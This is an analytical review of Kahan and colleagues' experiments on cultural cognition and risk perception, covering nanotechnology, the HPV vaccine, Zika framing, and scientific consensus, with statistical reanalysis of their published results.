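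Even the division that did reappear was smaller. Individualists and communitarians moved 0.27 points relative to each other in 2006, on a scale spanning 3 points, and 0.22 points in 2007, on a scale spanning 5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the 2007 score combined several answers, and such scores usually vary less from person to person than single answers do.

The sampling error is again large. Braman and colleagues don't give standard deviations, but if scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, each change in the gap between two equal halves of the sample had a standard error of about 0.11. The true change could then have been anywhere from roughly zero to 0.44 between individualists and communitarians, and from −0.16 to 0.28 between hierarchs and egalitarians. So we can't conclude from this experiment that one scale matters and the other doesn't. But individualism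 also divided people more than hierarchy did in 2006, which is some reason to think the difference is real.

People's fear of other environmental dangers, measured with three statements about global warming and nuclear power, predicted their opinion of nanotechnology better than either worldview scale did. The researchers ran a regression with all the characteristics together on the people who read the arguments. Environmental fear and prior knowledge had by far the strongest associations with concern about nanotechnology, while neither worldview scale had a statistically significant one.

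That is compatible with the theory, because the theory holds that values cause environmental fear, and holding the fear constant hides any effect values have through it. But the regression also fits a simpler explanation, that people who worry about nuclear power also worry about nanotechnology, whatever they think about equality or free markets.

The largest change in the table comes from the 8% of the sample, only about 30 people in each condition, who claimed to know more than a little about nanotechnology. Among them, those who read the arguments were much less worried than those who didn't (2.73 compared with 3.35). In 2006 the text had appeared to make familiar people slightly less favorable, so the two experiments gave opposite results for this group. The other 92%, who provide better evidence, averaged 3.67 without the arguments and 3.64 with them. For the second time, brief information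 did not noticeably win over people who were new to the subject.

### Experts with visible values

In the second stage, about 800 other people read the same two arguments, each now credited to an invented "policy expert" at a major university. The researchers gave each expert a photograph and a list of four books, and had checked with separate subjects that people would attribute the intended values to each one.

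There was one expert for each cultural type. The hierarchical individualist had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and the egalitarian communitarian had written *Raising Children: Avoiding Sexual Stereotypes* and *People Before Profit!* The hierarchical communitarian's books included *The Crisis of Authority* and *The Limits of Individual Rights*. The egalitarian individualist had written *A Free Market Defense of Workplace Equality*. None of the titles concerned nanotechnology.

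The researchers randomly assigned the arguments to the experts, which let them compare three conditions. In the expected pairing, an egalitarian expert argued for suspending the development of nanotechnology and a hierarchical expert argued for continuing it. In the reversed pairing, they swapped arguments. In the mixed condition, hierarchical and egalitarian experts were equally likely to argue either side. The researchers made similar comparisons between individualist and communitarian experts. The wording of the arguments never changed, so any systematic difference between the conditions must come from the speakers.

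Kahan and colleagues expected people to give more weight to an expert who seemed to share their values, a tendency they call cultural credibility. Most people can't judge a technical claim for themselves, so they must decide whom to trust. In the expected pairing, each group hears the argument it is already inclined to accept from someone it is inclined to trust, which should widen the gap between groups. In the reversed pairing, the person each group is inclined to trust makes the argument it is inclined to reject.

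Braman and colleagues publish the averages as labels on two graphs. The table below matches the labels to the conditions using the written description of the results. A few values are so close that swapping them would not change the pattern.

| Group | Definition only | Arguments without speakers | Expected pairing | Reversed pairing | Mixed experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | 3.65 | 3.70 | 3.76 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
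| Hierarchs | 3.65 | 3.64 | 3.59 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| *Egalitarians minus hierarchs* | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.17 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| Communitarians | 3.63 | 3.76 | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Individualists | 3.66 | 3.57 | 3.28 | 3.48 | 3.61 |
| *Communitarians minus individualists* | −0.03 | +0.19 | +0.42 | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The most striking result is that egalitarians and hierarchs swapped positions, as Braman and colleagues describe it. Egalitarians were 0.17 more worried than hierarchs with the expected pairing, but 0.30 less worried when each expert made the other's argument.

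However, nearly all of the reversal comes from the egalitarians. When an egalitarian expert defended continued development, egalitarians' concern was 0.36 lower than among those who read the arguments without speakers. Hierarchs' average concern was 3.64 both without speakers and when a hierarchical expert called for a suspension, which should have raised it. Their average stayed between 3.59 and 3.65 across all five conditions.

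Communitarians remained more worried than individualists in both pairings. The expected pairing widened the gap from 0.19 to 0.42, mainly because individualists became less worried when an expert who shared their values defended continued development. In the reversed pairing, the gap was 0.13. Individualists were, on average, less worried than they had been without speakers, even though the expert who shared their values was now urging caution. The reversal therefore occurred only on hierarchy-egalitarianism, where the arguments alone had produced almost no division.

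It is also unclear which experts were used in the comparison of individualists and communitarians. The text describes them as an egalitarian communitarian and a hierarchical individualist, but the graph labels them "EC" and "EI," which would make the second an egalitarian individualist. Braman and colleagues report that other pairs of experts had weaker effects, so the graph shows a favorable case, not the average result for individualist and communitarian experts.

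The researchers don't publish the number of people in each condition either. If every person saw two different experts drawn at random, about 270 of the 800 would have seen an egalitarian argue for suspension against a hierarch. Only about 70 would have seen any particular pair of experts arguing particular sides. The researchers report significant differences between conditions on both scales, but the result for egalitarians and hierarchs is probably based on much more data.

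### Does the speaker outweigh the argument?

Braman and colleagues conclude that biased assimilation appears to be much weaker than people's tendency to trust experts who share their values. They compare the effect of the arguments on the gaps between groups with the effect of changing the speaker. The arguments alone changed the gap between egalitarians and hierarchs by 0.06, while swapping the speakers changed it by 0.47, from +0.17 to −0.30.

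The contrast is much weaker for individualists and communitarians, at 0.22 for the arguments and 0.29 for exchanging the speakers. The exchange also combines two effects, because it removes a sympathetic speaker and adds an unsympathetic one. Half of each exchange figure is a fairer measure of one speaker's effect, which comes to about 0.24 for egalitarians and hierarchs but only 0.15 for individualists and communitarians. The speaker therefore clearly outweighed the content only on the hierarchy-egalitarianism scale.

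The researchers offer two explanations for why speakers matter. People may assume that an expert they trust knows more than they could learn from two short arguments. Or they may take the expert's position as a sign of what other people with their values think, and move toward it to stay in agreement with them. For the second explanation, the researchers cite *Party over Policy* (2003), a paper on group influence by Geoffrey Cohen, a psychologist on the team. If the first explanation is right, a trusted expert could still lose influence by appearing ignorant. Under the second, expertise might hardly matter. The experiment can't distinguish between them, because the researchers asked participants about nanotechnology and not about how knowledgeable or typical the experts seemed.

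In 2007 the team used the same method on a medical controversy. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with 1,538 adults on mandatory vaccination of schoolgirls against human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. The researchers expected hierarchs to worry *more* than egalitarians, because vaccinating girls might seem to condone sex outside traditional norms, and individualists to worry because a mandate intrudes on private decisions. They report evidence for both biased assimilation and cultural credibility, and Braman and colleagues call the effects of the speakers similarly dramatic. This makes it less likely that the nanotechnology result was a fluke, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same researchers used the same kind of fictional advocate. People could also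 draw on a public dispute over the vaccine, whereas few had heard anything about nanotechnology.

Publicity for the nanotechnology experiment went beyond the data. In a February 2008 press release, *Nanotechnology's Future Depends On Who The Public Trusts*, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies announced that people would tend to agree with the expert whose values were closest to their own, whatever position the expert took. Judging by the published averages, this describes egalitarians reasonably well but hierarchs poorly, since hierarchs reacted little, and about equally, to every combination of speaker and argument.

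### What fictional experts cannot show

The fictional experts came with lists of books about masculinity and immigration, which made their values much more obvious than those of most real experts. The experiment shows what can happen when an audience knows an expert's values and almost nothing else about them. It doesn't show how often people notice a real scientist's values, or whether those values still matter when people also know the scientist's record and employer and can see that the scientist knows the subject.

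A fictional expert also has no reputation to lose. In the reversed pairing, egalitarians apparently trusted an egalitarian who defended rapid commercial development, but they read the argument only once before answering the questions. Real advocates who break with their own side face colleagues who accuse them of being naive or bought, and their audience may decide that they were never on its side. If prominent people from both political parties were recruited to warn about AI, their influence would depend on keeping their own supporters' trust after speaking out. Braman and colleagues themselves consider the complete reversal unlikely outside the laboratory.

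They have more hope for the mixed condition, in which the cultural gaps almost disappeared. If the public could see experts of every outlook on both sides, they argue, neither position would become identified with one group. This "advocacy pluralism," as they call it, won't necessarily arise by itself, because experts have values too and may sort themselves into the expected pairing for the same reasons as everyone else.

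The evidence for advocacy pluralism is hard to interpret. There were two arguments, so each person in the mixed condition presumably saw only two experts, and the pairings varied from person to person. An egalitarian might have seen two egalitarians disagree, or an egalitarian and a hierarch on either side. If so, nobody saw what the researchers recommend, which is several experts with different values supporting each position. The gaps may have disappeared because opposite effects canceled out in the average.

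Kahan and Rejeski later argued that mixed experts deprive people of a mental shortcut, which makes them more likely to consider the arguments with an open mind. The experiment didn't measure how closely people attended to the arguments. All the averages in the mixed condition were within 0.05 of those for people who had read only the definition. People may have weighed two balanced arguments and stayed near the middle, or the arguments may have made little impression on them.

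Advocacy pluralism is also better suited to unsettled questions. In 2008 scientists did not know how dangerous nanomaterials were, so presenting experts on both sides would have given the public an accurate picture. Where most experts agree, giving each side equally prominent experts would reduce the division only by misrepresenting the evidence. It would then make more sense to find people with different values who all support the well-established position.

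### One text in four news stories

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had announced that the third experiment would combine different messages with different trusted messengers, but the researchers ran it without messengers. They used four versions of a fictitious newspaper article to test framing, which occurs when features of a presentation that are logically unrelated to the information influence people's beliefs.

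The researchers expected people to resist information when its presentation threatened their group's values, and to consider it more openly when the presentation affirmed those values. An earlier experiment by the team on climate change had suggested this. Individualists were more likely to accept scientific information about global warming if they learned that nuclear power could help solve it than if they learned that the solution was stricter pollution regulation. Those who heard about regulation were even less likely to believe in global warming than individualists who had received no scientific information.

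On April 27–30, 2008, 1,600 adults from a panel run by the polling firm Polimetrix each read one of the four articles. All four described a report in which scientists called for more research on nanotechnology. Each contained the same shaded box, with a definition and the balanced paragraphs on benefits and risks from the first experiment. Only the headline and the first and last paragraphs differed:

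- The consumer-goods story emphasized commercial products. The researchers expected it to affirm the values of hierarchical individualists, especially white men, who would then see less risk than egalitarian communitarians.
- The pollution-regulation story described how nanotechnology could help the government monitor industrial emissions. This was supposed to please egalitarian communitarians, threaten hierarchical individualists and reverse the pattern.
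- The green-business story described new markets for companies that clean up the environment. It was meant to appeal to both groups, so each should have worried less than after the story that threatened it.
- The national-security story was about defending against chemical and biological weapons. Here the researchers expected hierarchs, who value authority, to disagree with individualists, who might fear for their liberties.

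The emphasis on white men comes from earlier research showing that they tend to be less concerned about technological and environmental risks than women and minorities are. Kahan and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to white men with hierarchical and individualistic views.

The subjects then rated three statements: that nanotechnology's benefits are likely to be large, that its risks are likely to be large, and that its benefits will outweigh its risks. The researchers combined the answers into a six-point score, with higher numbers meaning more perceived risk. The three answers were not very closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha = .62). Unlike the 2007 scale, this one had no questions about regulation, so it comes closer to measuring what people believed.

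| Group | Consumer goods | Pollution regulation | Green business | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Men | 2.82 | 3.09 | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| Women | 3.26 | 3.17 | 3.32 | 3.38 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| All hierarchical individualists | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| White male hierarchical individualists | 2.74 | 3.18 | 2.89 | 2.99 |

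### A cultural gap that depends on white men

Kahan and colleagues report that the consumer-goods story divided the cultural groups as predicted. They are comparing egalitarian communitarians, who averaged 3.03, with *white male* hierarchical individualists, who averaged 2.74. Hierarchical individualists as a whole averaged 3.00, almost the same as egalitarian communitarians.

Of the 148 hierarchical individualists in this condition, 79 were white men. For the whole group to average 3.00, the other 69, who were women or members of minorities, must have averaged about 3.30. They were therefore more worried than the egalitarian communitarians, although they shared the worldview that is supposed to make people dismiss such risks.

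The published comparison also mixes culture with sex and race, because it compares white men with a group that includes both sexes and all races. Men and women of all worldviews differed by 0.44 after the same story, more than the 0.29 between the two cultural groups. Comparing white male hierarchical individualists with white male egalitarian communitarians would have shown how much of the gap came from values, but Kahan and colleagues don't report this. They had singled out white men in their hypotheses, so they didn't just pick a group to fit the data. They also cite earlier evidence that egalitarian communitarians are equally sensitive to environmental risks whatever their race or sex. But their results are about white male hierarchical individualists, not hierarchical individualists in general.

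The pollution-regulation story did eliminate this gap. White male hierarchical individualists averaged 3.18 after reading it, slightly above the egalitarian communitarians' 3.01. That difference was not statistically significant, but the change from the consumer-goods story was. Among white male hierarchical individualists, 49% agreed that the risks were likely to be large after the consumer-goods story, and 62% agreed after the pollution-regulation story.

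Nobody else seems to have reacted to the difference between these two stories as predicted. Egalitarian communitarians were expected to worry more after the story about commerce, but their averages were 3.03 and 3.01, and the share who thought the risks were large stayed at about 60%. The hierarchical individualists who weren't white men also averaged about the same after both stories. As with the experts in 2007, only one side appears to have moved, but this time it was the hierarchical individualist side.

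### Two failed predictions and a surprise

The green-business story was the researchers' best hope for a message that everyone could accept, but it failed. Egalitarian communitarians who read it averaged 3.14, which made them more worried than those who read the consumer-goods story that was supposed to threaten them. White male hierarchical individualists responded as predicted, averaging 2.89, well below the 3.18 of those who read about pollution regulation. (The researchers write at one point that both groups were more worried than after their threatening stories, but their figures contradict this for the white men.) The two groups were 0.25 apart, nearly as far as after the consumer-goods story.

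The prediction that hierarchs and individualists would divide over national security failed. Egalitarian communitarians were more worried after this story than after any other, averaging 3.36, while white male hierarchical individualists averaged 2.99. This was the largest gap between the two groups in the experiment.

The researchers were also surprised that people saw more risk in nanotechnology after reading that it could protect them from other dangers. Average perceived risk across all subjects was 3.26 after the national-security story and 3.06 after the consumer-goods story, a statistically significant difference. The green-business story also produced a higher average than the consumer-goods story, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .08).

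Kahan and colleagues suggest that readers' fear of the threats in the stories carried over to nanotechnology, even though the stories presented it as the remedy. The stories mentioned arsenic in groundwater and attacks with biological and chemical weapons, which are more alarming than anything in a story about consumer products.

This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure anxiety. The national-security story may instead have made readers take more seriously the balanced text's warning that invisible monitoring devices could threaten national security. In that case the story would have raised concern by drawing attention to a particular danger of nanotechnology, not by spreading a general fear.

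The experiment had no uninformed group, so we can't tell whether any of the stories raised or lowered concern compared with reading nothing. The national-security story may have worried people, or the consumer-goods story may have reassured them. For the same reason, the experiment can't show polarization. The researchers relied on their first experiment as evidence that the balanced text by itself divides people. But that experiment used a different panel and a different question, and no group in 2008 read the text without a story.

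Other researchers had found that framing does not always matter. Kahan and colleagues cite *Framing Effects on Risk Perception of Nanotechnology* (2008), in which Schütz and Wiedemann tested several ways of presenting the technology. People judged its risks differently depending on whether they read about multinational companies or small and medium-sized ones, but it made no difference whether the presentation emphasized benefits to health, the economy or the environment.

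### The recommendations of 2009

Kahan and Rejeski published the three experiments together in April 2009, with advice for scientists and governments. They mainly warned against assuming that accurate information would spread through the public on its own, which they called the "spontaneous-enlightenment fallacy." They thought nanotechnology would probably become as divisive as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms if nobody intervened. Like Braman and colleagues, they wanted the public to see experts with diverse values on both sides of the question.

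They made three formal recommendations. First, every major government or university program that funds nanotechnology, or the study of its risks, should also pay for research on how to communicate those risks. Second, this research should focus on message framing, which they considered the most promising way to keep people receptive to sound information. Third, researchers should work with nanotechnology scientists and test messages in the field, using real applications, data and experts.

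The priority on framing is odd given the results. The mixed experts at least coincided with a smaller cultural gap, whereas the one story intended to appeal to everyone left people divided. Kahan and Rejeski argue that framing is urgent partly because its effects are so unpredictable. If a well-meant story about cleaning up pollution can make people more afraid, communicators who guess at the right message could easily make the division worse.

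Kahan and colleagues wanted the public to be ready to accept whatever scientists found out about the dangers of nanotechnology. They were not trying to make people like the technology, and they took no position on how dangerous it was. They thought that nobody who wanted the public to get it right could have a strong view before scientists had done the necessary research.

They also didn't claim to know how to achieve this. They couldn't fully explain why the green-business and national-security stories had failed, and they acknowledged that their laboratory conditions were too remote from real nanotechnology research to yield a communication strategy. In the brief's opening paragraph, Kahan and Rejeski wrote that scientists had only begun to investigate nanotechnology's risks, and that the understanding of how to communicate them was "even more primitive."

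## What happened to opinion on nanotechnology, and why some risks divide people, 2009 to 2017

Nanotechnology did not come to divide Americans as nuclear power had, although Kahan and Rejeski thought in 2009 that it probably would if nobody intervened. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) wrote that no American cultural group of any meaningful size was "up in arms" over nanotechnology in consumer products. They listed it with genetically modified food and mad cow disease among the many dangers that could have divided Americans but hadn't. They made the remark in passing, without survey figures, but earlier polls and reviews support it.

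### Low awareness and mild approval

At the end of the decade, many Americans had still heard nothing about nanotechnology. Their share in the yearly Hart polls was 42% in 2006 and 2007, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009, according to *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*. Awareness rose only slightly, if at all, while the market grew quickly. By mid-2010 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had counted more than 1,000 consumer products whose makers claimed to use nanotechnology. News coverage was rare and mostly about technological progress. Journalists began to write about health risks more often, but not often enough to start a national debate.

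Satterfield and colleagues combined surveys published up to 2008 and found that about half of respondents were unfamiliar with nanotechnology. Overall, people expected more benefits than risks, and those who knew more about it were slightly more favorable. According to Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech*, the researchers put more emphasis on how easily opinion could still change than on the absence of angry opponents.

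Values did have some influence. The most consistent predictor of a person's opinion of nanotechnology was their attitude toward science in general. People with strong environmental values were less favorable in several studies of European opinion, and conservatives were sometimes more favorable than others. One American study found that religious people were less willing to support public funding for nanotechnology, even among those who knew a relatively large amount about it. That is close to what cultural cognition predicts, because the same knowledge went with different conclusions in different groups. But the researchers only observed who knew more, so the result has the same self-selection problem as the familiarity polls.

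*Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?* reports a study of how opinions form over time, which surveyed a panel of 76 American citizens and 177 nanotechnology experts. At first the citizens' views of the risks and benefits resembled the experts'. By the first follow-up survey the citizens had begun to diverge, mainly over "societal" risks, which seemed to concern them more than risks to health and the environment. This gap is between the public and experts, and a panel of 76 citizens is too small to show much about gaps between cultural types.

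Most of the other studies were single surveys, which can't show whether groups are moving apart. The Hart polls repeated their questions every year, but groups can move apart while the national average stays the same. So the main evidence that nanotechnology didn't divide the public is that no public fight broke out. This is good evidence that there was no conflict on the scale of the one over nuclear power, but weaker evidence that no modest cultural gap opened up.

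### A vaccine that did divide people

While nanotechnology was attracting little attention, Americans were arguing about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). Federal health officials had recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12. The vaccine was already a political issue when Kahan's team ran their HPV experiment in April and August 2007. By 2009, only Virginia and the District of Columbia had made it compulsory for schoolgirls.

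Everyone in the experiment read that some public health experts favored universal vaccination and others opposed it. Then 254 people answered questions immediately, while another 252 first read an argument on each side. The argument in favor was that the vaccine protected against the types of HPV responsible for 70% of the cancers caused by the virus, and that regulators had certified it as safe. The argument against was that it did not protect against the types responsible for the other 30%, could have side effects, and might make vaccinated girls feel safe enough to have more sex without condoms. The researchers combined the answers to seven questions into a four-point score, with higher numbers meaning more perceived risk.

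| Group | No arguments | Both arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.31 | 2.81 | +0.50 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.38 | 3.09 | +0.71 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.22 | 2.52 | +0.30 |
| *Gap between the two types* | 0.16 | 0.57 | +0.41 |

The figures for the two types are regression estimates for people one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. Many simulated respondents could be more extreme than that. The change in the gap has a standard error of 0.15, so the true change was probably between 0.1 and 0.7.

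Kahan and colleagues count this as polarization due to biased assimilation, and the gap did grow. But both types became more worried, whereas in the 2006 nanotechnology experiment they had moved in opposite directions. The argument against vaccination seems to have impressed everyone, hierarchical individualists most of all. The widening of the gap was also statistically significant only when the researchers combined the hierarchy and individualism scales, not for hierarchy (p = .08) or individualism (p = .40) alone.

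Another 1,032 people read the same arguments, presented as the views of two of the fictional experts the team also used in its nanotechnology experiment, with their photographs and book titles. This time the researchers measured how close each subject's worldview was to each expert's. Subjects tended to see more risk when the expert who opposed vaccination was closer to their own worldview than the expert who supported it.

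The researchers used this relationship to estimate how much it could matter which expert made which argument. If a hierarchical individualist opposed vaccination and an egalitarian communitarian supported it, hierarchical individualists in the audience would score 3.27 and egalitarian communitarians 2.44, a gap of 0.83. The gap would be 0.50 if both experts were equally close to the participant, and 0.16 if the experts swapped arguments.

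The regression behind these estimates assumes that a given difference in cultural distance has the same effect on everyone, so the two sides would look equally responsive to a sympathetic expert even if they weren't. In the nanotechnology experiment, egalitarians reacted strongly to the expert's identity and hierarchs hardly at all. The published HPV estimates can't show whether something similar happened with the vaccine.

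### When a position becomes a badge

Kahan also compared the HPV dispute with the response to the hepatitis B vaccine, and the comparison changed his account of how risks become political. Like HPV, hepatitis B is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. A few years earlier, health officials had recommended vaccinating adolescents against it, and nearly every state had agreed. While legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine.

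Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to how people first heard about each vaccine. State health agencies routinely added the hepatitis B vaccine to their schedules, and most parents learned of it from a pediatrician. Whatever their religion or party, they could see that parents like themselves were having their children vaccinated. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine wanted to secure the market before a competing product arrived, so it sought fast approval for a vaccine for girls only and campaigned for state laws making vaccination compulsory. People then learned about the HPV vaccine from political news, where commentators were already calling it a "slut shot" and accusing each other of valuing virginity over life or using girls as laboratory rats.

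This comparison suggests that a risk doesn't divide people just because it touches on their values. Kahan and colleagues point out that genetically modified food causes bitter disputes in France but not in the United States, and that Americans turned against nuclear power while the French took pride in it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* calls this position the "particularity thesis" and contrasts it with the claims that the public is generally uneasy about science and that conservatives distrust it.

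In the revised account, cultural cognition usually helps people agree. Nobody can check most of the science they depend on, so people learn whom to believe from those around them, who mostly share their outlook. A group that kept misleading its members about serious dangers would not last long, so different groups should usually come to accept the same facts, even though their members trust different people.

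People divide over a risk when a position on it becomes a sign of group membership. Kahan and colleagues think this happens through "culturally antagonistic memes," inflammatory arguments that one group uses to stigmatize another. Once such arguments circulate widely, people have a reason to hold the belief that their group expects. An individual's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it may affect whether friends and colleagues trust them. Protecting those relationships can be rational for each person even if it leaves society unable to agree on the evidence.

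The claim that misleading groups die out is most convincing for dangers that cause harm quickly. A community that thought a common poison was safe would soon learn otherwise, but one that is wrong about a rare disease, or about something that may happen decades from now, could go on being wrong with little harm to itself. The revised account therefore gives less reason to expect agreement about distant or uncertain risks, even without a political campaign.

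Kahan and colleagues revised the theory partly because, as they acknowledge, it is "in danger of explaining everything and hence nothing" unless something explains when groups diverge. But the revision makes the result of the 2006 nanotechnology experiment harder to explain. The experiment's two balanced paragraphs contained no inflammatory arguments, and few readers had heard any elsewhere. If people normally need antagonistic messages before they divide, those readers should not have divided. Either the general associations of a new technology can sometimes divide people as a political dispute does, or the original result was partly due to chance.

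### Tying a virus to climate change and immigration

To test the revised account, Kahan and colleagues needed a danger that people had not yet fought over. They chose Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe brain defects in babies infected before birth. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had been polling Americans about Zika for months and had found no meaningful differences by ideology or religion. But activists were already linking the virus to other causes. Opponents of immigration warned that migrants would bring it into the country, and climate campaigners said that warming would spread the mosquitoes.

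Between April 22 and May 11, 2016, 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories about Zika. All three contained the same accurate health information and the same official advice on sex and pregnancy. One had a neutral public-health headline. Another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread Zika, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group's claim that immigrants could spread it. The last two stories had parallel wording, and each added Zika to a list of familiar complaints, about droughts and hurricanes in one and about crime and welfare costs in the other.

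The researchers measured concern with two questions: how much risk Zika posed to health in the United States, and how worried people were that it would reach their area. The table again shows regression estimates, where 0 is the sample average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Group | Public health | Global warming | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | −0.20 | −0.49 | +0.16 |
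| Egalitarian communitarians | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | +0.13 | −0.08 | +0.27 |
| Egalitarian individualists | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| *Egalitarian communitarians minus hierarchical individualists* | +0.45 | +0.74 | −0.21 |

Hierarchical individualists were less worried about Zika when a story linked it to global warming, and more worried when a story linked it to immigration. Egalitarian communitarians were less worried after the immigration story than after the public-health story. The health information was identical, so the political framing must have caused these differences.

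Kahan and colleagues see this as strong support for the idea that antagonistic messages can create a cultural conflict. The reversal between the two main types is impressive, but they were only about half as far apart after the immigration story as after the neutral one (0.21 compared with 0.45). The gap between the other two types widened, though, from 0.20 to 0.44.

The global-warming story did push the main types further apart, by about 0.3, and all of the increase came from hierarchical individualists. Judging by the published margins of error, the true increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.6.

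Kahan and colleagues chose Zika because they believed it did not divide the public, yet the main types were already 0.45 apart after reading the neutral story, which gave plain public-health advice. They had anticipated that individualists and communitarians might differ here, because news about a health emergency suggests government action. Everyone in the experiment read a story, so we can't tell whether the neutral one created this gap or revealed one that earlier polling had missed. If it created the gap, public-health information can divide people somewhat even without inflammatory material.

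Reading either of the political stories also seems to have made people slightly less accurate about the virus, lowering their scores on a test of facts about Zika by 0.12 standard deviations. Some statements on the test were false but alarming, such as that Europe was having an outbreak. The researchers compared how people responded to these statements when fear of Zika suited their group's outlook and when it didn't.

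People of average scientific ability showed little difference, about 3 or 4 percentage points. Among people one standard deviation above average, the difference was 21 to 27 points on the three statements the researchers use as illustrations. Kahan and colleagues consider this their most compelling evidence. It suggests that people who are good at evaluating evidence can use that ability to defend what their group believes. It also counts against the idea that subjects were merely saving effort by copying the position of a familiar political group, since the most capable subjects should then have copied the least.

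When the researchers sorted subjects by left-right politics instead of cultural worldview, however, they could not reproduce the main findings. They use this as a further argument that people were not just following partisan cues. This is puzzling because they also maintain that worldviews and left-right politics are two ways to measure the same underlying loyalty. Climate change and immigration are among the most partisan subjects in American politics. If group loyalty had spread attitudes about these subjects to Zika, one would expect the effect to appear among Democrats and Republicans too, or at least among liberals and conservatives.

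The stories had no detectable effect on which policies people supported. Most subjects already wanted action against Zika, including money for a vaccine and for disease control, so their answers had little room to vary. Kahan and colleagues argue that opinions on policy might also change after repeated exposure. They could be right, but a single reading can't show that, and the subjects might have forgotten the story by the following week.

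The researchers advised health agencies to reach the public early, before opinions become tied to other disputes. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*, Kahan described politically loaded messages as "a public health concern as much as the disease itself." The researchers were more cautious in the journal article, where they acknowledged that nobody knew whether the effect would occur outside the laboratory.

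### Why nanotechnology stayed out of politics

Nanotechnology may have stayed uncontroversial because nobody with influence turned it into a political cause. No manufacturer campaigned for laws requiring its use, and the national press rarely discussed its dangers. People who noticed it at all saw the word on products such as sunscreen. If so, the division that Kahan's team saw in 2006 was an early sign of a conflict that never developed. The HPV and Zika experiments make this explanation plausible because they show that people's values can influence their judgment of a medical risk when the messages or messengers are political.

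The effect of balanced information may also have been too weak to matter all along. The 2006 result was compatible with almost no division. In the team's second nanotechnology experiment, in 2007, opposed arguments moved individualists and communitarians apart but hardly changed the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians. Both experiments measured opinions right after about a minute of reading. In ordinary life people would mix this information with advertising, conversation and their own experience of the products, and a small initial difference could easily disappear.

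Kahan and colleagues had predicted what would happen as people learned about nanotechnology, but by 2009 more than a third of Americans had still heard nothing about it. If the public never received the information, we can't infer from the absence of a dispute how people would have responded to it. The later history of nanotechnology does show that a technology can spread through the economy for years without causing the kind of public argument that Kahan and Rejeski feared.

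Both explanations could be partly right. Political conflict may be able to divide people over almost any technology, while neutral information has little effect by itself. This seems to fit the evidence best, because it agrees with the revised theory that antagonistic messages cause division, and it could be true even if the small 2006 experiment measured its effect inaccurately. If so, the Zika results, however strong, are not a reason to think that balanced paragraphs divide the public.

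A larger experiment could test this directly by giving some people the 2006 paragraphs, some the same paragraphs with hostile political commentary, and some only a definition. If the paragraphs alone separated the cultural types, and the same people were still divided a month later, the original finding would look much stronger. If only the commentary separated them, the danger would come from the politics. Suppose the true change in the gap were 0.16, half of what the team reported, and answers varied by about one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 1,200 people of each main type who read the paragraphs and as many who didn't. Those two types make up about two-thirds of the public, so the experiment would need more than 7,000 subjects before adding the group that reads the commentary.

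Bolsen and Druckman (2015) ran survey experiments with national samples on the politicization of carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon) and hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas, reported in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*. Warning people in advance about politicization weakened its effects and made people more responsive to information on which scientists agreed. Since there were effects to weaken, opinion on nanotubes must be open to political influence. That supports half of the argument from missing politics. Testing the other half, that opposed cultural groups would respond by moving apart, would require comparing those groups.

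Evidence from outside experiments would be even more persuasive. A local dispute over a nanotechnology factory or laboratory would expose some communities to political arguments but not other, similar ones. Researchers could survey both groups before and after the dispute to see whether the cultural gap grew only in the exposed communities. Berkeley's regulation of nanoparticles in 2006 was an early opportunity for such a study, but the city probably had so few hierarchical individualists that it would have been a poor place to look for a cultural gap.

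## Telling people what experts agree on: the dispute over climate messages, 2011 to 2026

Scientists had not reached firm conclusions about the risks of nanotechnology, but they have about the cause of climate change. Some researchers think the best way to inform a divided public is to tell people how many scientists agree, which they call a consensus message. Kahan doubted that this would work, because people who disagree about a danger may also disagree about who the experts are.

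### Who counts as an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2010, in print 2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked why the public stays divided over facts on which expert scientists largely agree. They presented scientists with strong credentials to a large national sample of Americans, varied the position each scientist took, and asked whether each one was an expert. People were more willing to recognize a scientist as an expert if the scientist took the position most common among people who shared their values.

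Here people judged the expert by the conclusion the expert reached, whereas in the team's 2007 nanotechnology experiment they had judged an argument partly by the values of the expert who made it. Kahan argued that the same bias affects what people think the consensus is, so announcing a consensus would not by itself end a cultural dispute.

This behavior is sometimes reasonable. Someone who is confident that smoking causes cancer should think less of a doctor who denies it. But if two groups start with opposite beliefs and both judge experts this way, neither will learn much from the experts it rejects.

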